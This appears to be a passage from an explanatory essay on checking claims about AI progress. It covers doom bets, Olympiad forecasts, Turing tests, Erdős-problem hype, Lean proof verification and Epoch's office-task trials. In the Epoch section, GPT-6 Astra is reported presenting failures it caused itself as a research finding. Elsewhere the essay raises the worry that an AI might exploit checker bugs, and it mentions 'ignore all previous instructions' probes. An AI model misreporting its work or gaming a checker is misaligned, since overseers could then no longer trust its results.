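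Paying the pessimist first lets him enjoy the money if he is right. But Yudkowsky gains only if he spends the $100 before the world ends, since savings would then be worthless. If he puts the chance of AI ending the world by the deadline at *p*, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*) on average. If he values a dollar in 2017 the same as a dollar in 2030, he breaks even when $200 × (1 − *p*) = $100, or *p* = 50 per cent.

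Most people would rather have money sooner, which lowers the chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even. If he values money 2 per cent more for each year he gets it earlier, $100 in 2017 is worth as much to him as $129 in 2030, and he breaks even at a 35 per cent chance of doom. At about 5.5 per cent a year, $100 grows to $200 over the thirteen years, so at that rate he could accept the bet without believing in doom at all. Caplan himself called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

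In 2026 Caplan made a second bet of this kind, paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn's debt doubles in under four years instead of thirteen. The table treats the wait as four years and gives the chance of doom at which each man would break even.

| Extra value of having money a year sooner | Yudkowsky breaks even at | Colbourn breaks even at |
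|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19 per cent a year above inflation. Unless he is desperate for cash, this makes his bet much better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's, although the two bets look almost identical.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the 2017 bet as a strong statement of what he believed. He wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against Donald Trump's election and one against the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly wanted him to bet on the world's survival.

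In another bet in the same comments, a reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both things happening is below 1 per cent. He could think so because he expects such an AI to destroy the world, or because he doubts that anyone will build one. His other writings make clear that his reason was the first.

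### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky also staked his reputation, but no money, on a forecast about AI and mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six very hard problems, and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold medals. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI could win gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) reports that he gave it an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

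In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) is Google's account. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won the bet.

Both men had thought this result unlikely, and it is only weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should now give Yudkowsky a 67 per cent chance. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and his chance would have risen only to 52 per cent. Starting from even odds, Yudkowsky would need five independent wins like this one to bring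 the odds to 32 to 1. Christiano had worked most of this out before the result, and wished they had more bets.

He also agreed with a reader that it would be reasonable to change one's mind even less, because neither man had thought about the contest very carefully. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled first thinking that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within the week, only because he had looked at past problems and the scores needed for medals.

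The two men had also worded their forecasts differently. Christiano's required an AI built before the contest began, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the forecasts, argued about the difference for months. One thought that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that an AI built after a contest could not count. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano posted a long list of terms in the same market. The AI had to work within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours a day, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He would have put the chance of success at about 10 per cent if companies could keep trying the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

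The gold medals were weaker evidence of AI's progress than either forecaster might have hoped. Both models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), those five were no harder than problems that AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. If the set had included two hard problems, as is more typical, both companies might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won even though the models were just as good. Epoch AI did think the results showed that the models had become more reliable, because each could submit only one answer to each problem.

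Christiano had said in advance that the result would bear little on his main disagreements with Yudkowsky, such as whether AI progress would be continuous and whether the economy would grow very fast before the Singularity. They had looked for bets on these without success. Yudkowsky suggested that if Christiano was wrong, the world would end before its economy ever doubled within four years. Christiano was happy to bet on this but could not find a satisfying way for Yudkowsky to win much before the world ended.

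### Objections to betting

Caplan's method solves only part of that problem. The pessimist gets the money in time to use it, but the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay it. One of Caplan's readers thought the belief itself added to this risk, since people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save. If there were a 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky would never pay, his average repayment would fall by a fifth. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, he would then break even at a 19 per cent chance of doom instead of 35 per cent. The reputational stakes are even more lopsided, because nobody would survive to credit the pessimist with a correct forecast.

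Caplan added that he had never met anyone who feared AI and was borrowing huge sums to enjoy their last years, as he thought anyone serious obviously would. But serious fear need not lead to such borrowing. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent must also plan for an equal chance of surviving with ruinous debts, and banks rarely lend large sums without security. It makes more sense for that person to spend somewhat more and save somewhat less, which outsiders would hardly notice.

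Long bets also tie up money. In 2022 one trader pushed the play-money Olympiad market down from 58 to 40 per cent and called the price a steal, but complained that the stake would be locked up for years. The market's traders had begun far closer to the truth than either Christiano or Yudkowsky, though a price that one person can move by 18 points is weak evidence of a consensus. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* points out that on Long Bets, half the growth of the invested stakes goes to the Long Now Foundation. At 3 per cent a year, $20,000 would grow to about $44,400 in 27 years, but the winner's charity would get about $29,900 if the foundation took half of each year's growth.

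Hanson had anticipated this objection in his original design. He wanted the bank to hold the stakes in shares or bonds, so that a winning coupon would pay its dollar plus the investment's earnings. Traders could also sell before the verdict. In his story, Pat sells at 98 cents five years before the judging date, once nearly everybody agrees. These are good answers for a busy market, but two friends with a private bet have no one to sell to, and neither answer helps people with nothing to invest. A $100 bet may be a week's food for one person and trivial for another, so an observer can learn little from a refusal without knowing what the person can afford.

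Bad terms are harder to fix. Hanson wanted judges to approve the wording before trading began, and he allowed them to postpone a verdict or call off all bets if they could not decide. These rules would have prevented most of the quarrels over the Olympiad, but even perfectly clear Olympiad terms could have had little to do with whether AI would take off suddenly. Making several bets on different parts of a dispute is a better remedy, though each takes time to negotiate. Another is to let someone use judgement in settling the bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls his own summary of their disagreement about AI and the economy "vague poetry" and then gives literal terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that at least one of several dramatic changes happened in some year by the end of 2044. Caplan can therefore settle the bet even if official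 statistics are unreliable, but this works only because Karnofsky trusts him to rule against himself.

Critics of Hanson also objected that a bet shows only how confident someone is. If a builder offers to bet $1,000 that a balcony will hold, the owner learns less than from an engineer's calculations, which another engineer can check. Hanson replied that arguing also takes time and effort, that people both argue and bet to persuade, and that, other things being equal, people who believe something more strongly will bet more on it. He is right that a bet is evidence. It is most useful when nobody can check the bettor's reasons or when the bettor has a good record, and it is weak when the bettor is rich, reckless or looking for publicity.

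The most serious worry is that pressure to bet would silence people with improbable but valuable ideas. Suppose a researcher gives a hard takeoff by 2040 a 10 per cent chance. That would be worth preparing for, but a $1,000 bet on it at even odds would lose her $800 on average. She would be right to refuse, but onlookers might conclude that she didn't mean what she said. If refusing were embarrassing enough, researchers would learn to speak up only for ideas they thought more likely than not to be true, and someone like Wegener who gave his own theory a 20 per cent chance would keep quiet.

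Hanson answered that the odds should depend on how unusual the view is. Someone who correctly sides with a small minority should gain far more than someone who correctly sides with the majority. At odds of 9 to 1, the researcher would risk $1,000 to win $9,000 and break even on average. This meets the objection in a market, where the price sets the odds, but not on Long Bets or in an ordinary challenge between two people, where even odds are customary. A challenger who wants to know whether the researcher is sincere should therefore ask what odds she would accept, and not treat her refusal of an even bet as evidence against her.

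## Demonstrations that outsiders can check

A working machine can show whether people are right, whereas a bet shows only how confident they are. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a mechanical figure, later known as the Turk, that played chess and beat most of its opponents. Before each game he opened the doors of its cabinet to show the audience the machinery. A strong human player was hiding inside, so the wins were real but the audience was wrong to credit them to the machine.

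A demonstration of AI is most informative when it meets three conditions:

1. The people giving it fix the task and the standard for success beforehand.
2. Outsiders can inspect the result or repeat the demonstration.
3. The people giving it disclose how much of the work humans did.

Demonstrators who choose the task after seeing the results can pick one that makes the system look good. If outsiders cannot inspect the result, they have only the demonstrator's word for it. If nobody discloses how much people contributed, the audience may credit a machine with a person's work, as the Turk's audiences did.

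### Eugene Goostman

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test. After five-minute typed conversations, ten of the thirty judges, or 33 per cent, thought it was human. The organisers required more than 30 per cent for a pass.

The organisers had fixed the task beforehand, but they had made it too easy. The 30 per cent threshold came from Turing's 1950 forecast of how often computers would fool people by about 2000, and he did not propose it as a pass mark. A judge who could not tell people from programs and guessed would be wrong about half the time. Goostman fooled only ten of the thirty judges. The announcement also depended on a single judge, since nine would have been exactly 30 per cent.

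Goostman's persona was a thirteen-year-old boy whose first language was not English, so judges could blame its ignorance on youth and its strange sentences on limited English. The organisers did not hide this persona, but it meant the program could pass without being able to hold an ordinary adult conversation.

People around the world congratulated Kurzweil, thinking he had won his bet with Kapor, but he replied that the announcement was premature. He thought the persona restricted the conversation and that five minutes was short enough to fool naive judges. When he talked to Goostman himself, he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. It answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It gave much the same answer to a later question about marbles in boxes, and it repeatedly said he hadn't told it where he lived, although he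 had.

Kurzweil's rejection of the result is more believable because accepting it would have helped his side of the wager. But he also had something to gain from rejecting it, since he had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would announce success too early and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk the claims. Readers don't need to weigh these motives, because he published the whole conversation and they can judge the answers about the marbles for themselves.

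### GPT-4.5 and the 2025 test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a much better experiment. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers ran the experiment first with 126 psychology students at their university in San Diego and then with 158 people recruited online. They analysed 1,023 rounds in total.

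They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model little more than to convince the questioner that it was human. In the persona set, they told it to behave like a nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who used slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often questioners picked the machine as the human.

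| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's 23 per cent makes Goostman's 33 per cent look much less impressive, although the two tests used different judges and procedures. GPT-4.5 without the persona also scored above the 30 per cent pass mark used in Reading. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if questioners cannot reliably tell it from a person.

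A machine can seem to meet this standard only because the sample is too small. If it fools people in four games out of ten, ten games are too few to show that its true rate is below 50 per cent, and a careless researcher might announce that it had passed. Jones and Bergen dealt with this by including ELIZA, which questioners did reliably recognise. GPT-4.5 with the persona also fooled questioners significantly more than 50 per cent of the time in both groups, so neither a small sample nor guesswork can explain its success.

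The experiment meets all three conditions. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, released anonymous transcripts of every conversation, and published the instructions they gave the models. They chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, but then tested it on new participants, so its success could not have been due merely to luck in those trials.

The persona still gave the model an excuse for not knowing things, as Goostman's did. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result, since the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is only partly convincing, because if questioners expect an AI to be polite and well informed, a curt and ignorant machine may seem more human than a polite student. Some questioners picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be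 so rude.

Most questioners were also gentle. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by experts. He thinks there is no single Turing test, and that it is better to ask whether a system has consistently passed many tests with many judges. GPT-4.5 passed a friendly test, and the two-hour interviews that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on leave far more room for probing.

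### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that records which ones people have solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff began posting about their GPT-5 model's work on these problems. In the first post, they made the modest claim that GPT-5 had found an existing solution, about twenty years old, to one of them.

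The claim then grew as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten more problems "listed as open", which referred to their status on the website. Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven others. His wording implied that nobody had solved the ten problems before.

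Thomas Bloom corrected Weil "right away", according to The Decoder. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions to the problems. Fortune (2025) quotes Bloom's description of Weil's post as "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil soon deleted the post.

Weil may well have believed what he wrote, though his company stood to gain from it. The mistake was corrected quickly because the claim named particular problems, and the person who kept the list could see at once what had gone wrong. A vaguer claim, such as that GPT-5 was now doing original mathematics, would have been much harder to correct. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding existing solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, since this can save mathematicians from spending a year on a problem that has already been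 solved.

OpenAI was more careful the following May, when it announced that a model had overturned a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly eighty years. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the company published the result with supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom. His support was especially good evidence because he had already contradicted OpenAI in public when it was wrong.

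### What a proof checker verifies

Even an independent mathematician such as Thomas Bloom can overlook a mistake in a long proof. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, but mathematicians leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, and errors often occur in those gaps. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step is there and obeys the rules. Checking a proof this way takes no ingenuity, even though finding it may take a century. As with a completed sudoku, anyone can do the check, and the result doesn't depend on the skill or honesty of whoever produced the solution.

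Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It can establish that someone has proved a statement "but not whether it is the intended statement", as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer can leave out "positive" when writing this in Lean. The statement is then false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

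That slip is harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the programmer accidentally required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive and less than 2, all three would have to be 1. Since 1 + 1 is not 1, the computer would accept a very short proof, and someone who didn't read the statement might think the proof established Fermat's theorem.

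Readers therefore need to check what a piece of Lean code proves. OpenAI's collection of October 2026 contained 722 papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena points out that in about 38 of these cases (13 per cent), the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covered only a lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

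The checker may also have faults. Every Lean proof must pass a small program called the kernel, and in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding bugs in it. People worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI try this unless asked to, but he still thought the checkers needed to be stronger. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people run the same proof through several checkers by different programmers, because the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

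Breitner also supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that the checker is logically consistent. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself. He adds that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner made a second version in a different programming language.

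### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and the Lean code rather than an ordinary paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

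Maier observes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. On that record alone, a sensible reader would have ignored the note, but a successful check can outweigh the record. If only one such claim in a thousand is right, and the checkers always accept a correct proof but accept a wrong one only one time in a million, the odds after a successful check are about 1,000 to 1 that the proof is correct.

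The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined the wording, so Alpöge could not have chosen a version that was easier to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and ran the proof through several checkers, including con-leche.

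The proof was found with Claude and accepted by a checker that Claude wrote. Lean's official kernel and checkers by other programmers accepted it too, so the verification does not depend only on Claude's own checker. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the verification on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published his scripts so that others could run the same checks.

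After this, Alpöge's reputation no longer mattered for judging whether the proof was correct, though it probably affected how quickly people looked at it. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to examine 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a much bigger machine. An unknown amateur with 17 million lines of code might have waited a long time for volunteers with enough computing power.

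The certificate also doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with help from three AI systems, but it relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure of the result well before any of them could explain the whole argument.

### Who deserves the credit

People who agree that the proof is correct describe its origin differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof", and Breitner calls it "AI-written". Checking the proof doesn't show who wrote it, because the same 17 million lines would pass whoever the author was. To divide the credit fairly, people would need a record of who suggested the main ideas, who noticed the dead ends and how many attempts failed.

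Such a record would also help people forecast what AI can do. If Alpöge supplied the decisive idea, the proof shows what a professional number theorist can achieve with Claude. If Claude could have found it for anyone who typed in the problem, AI no longer needs an expert's help even with some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Both would be extraordinary, but the second would be much stronger evidence that AI could soon do research by itself. Alpöge's own account is useful but hard to weigh, since he has an incentive as a mathematician to emphasise his own part and as an Anthropic employee to emphasise Claude's.

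### From one result to general progress

Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory over Kasparov was poor evidence about other kinds of work. Claude also writes programs, letters and reports, so the Riemann proof is better evidence of broad ability. But AI advanced quickly in mathematics partly because computers can check the answers, as Patel noted, whereas no program can check whether a research plan is worth pursuing.

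In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks of that sort from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a human colleague. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these standards on average.

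A score of 65 per cent does not mean that the models could do 65 per cent of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had handed it in (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying, and someone who had not looked at the set-up might have believed it.

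Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious handicap on tasks without an outside checker, because a system that can't recognise better work will struggle to correct its own.

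AI passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the results do not show that AI is useless in an office. The scores may also rise quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, though the comparison holds only if Epoch graded both in the same way. The graders were judging the kind of work they do themselves, so outsiders cannot check their marks as they can check a proof.

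The model that leads in mathematics may not even lead in programming, where computers can also check much of the work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but a buyer who chose a model for programming by its mathematics score would have missed the one that scored higher on software.

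Some experienced users are more impressed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His opening example is a video the model made from a single request. He published the request and said he gave no further feedback, so readers know what he contributed. But he had asked for the most impressive thing the model could create, which left it free to choose a task that suited it. Epoch used tasks that its staff needed to do anyway, so its results are a better guide to what an employer would get.
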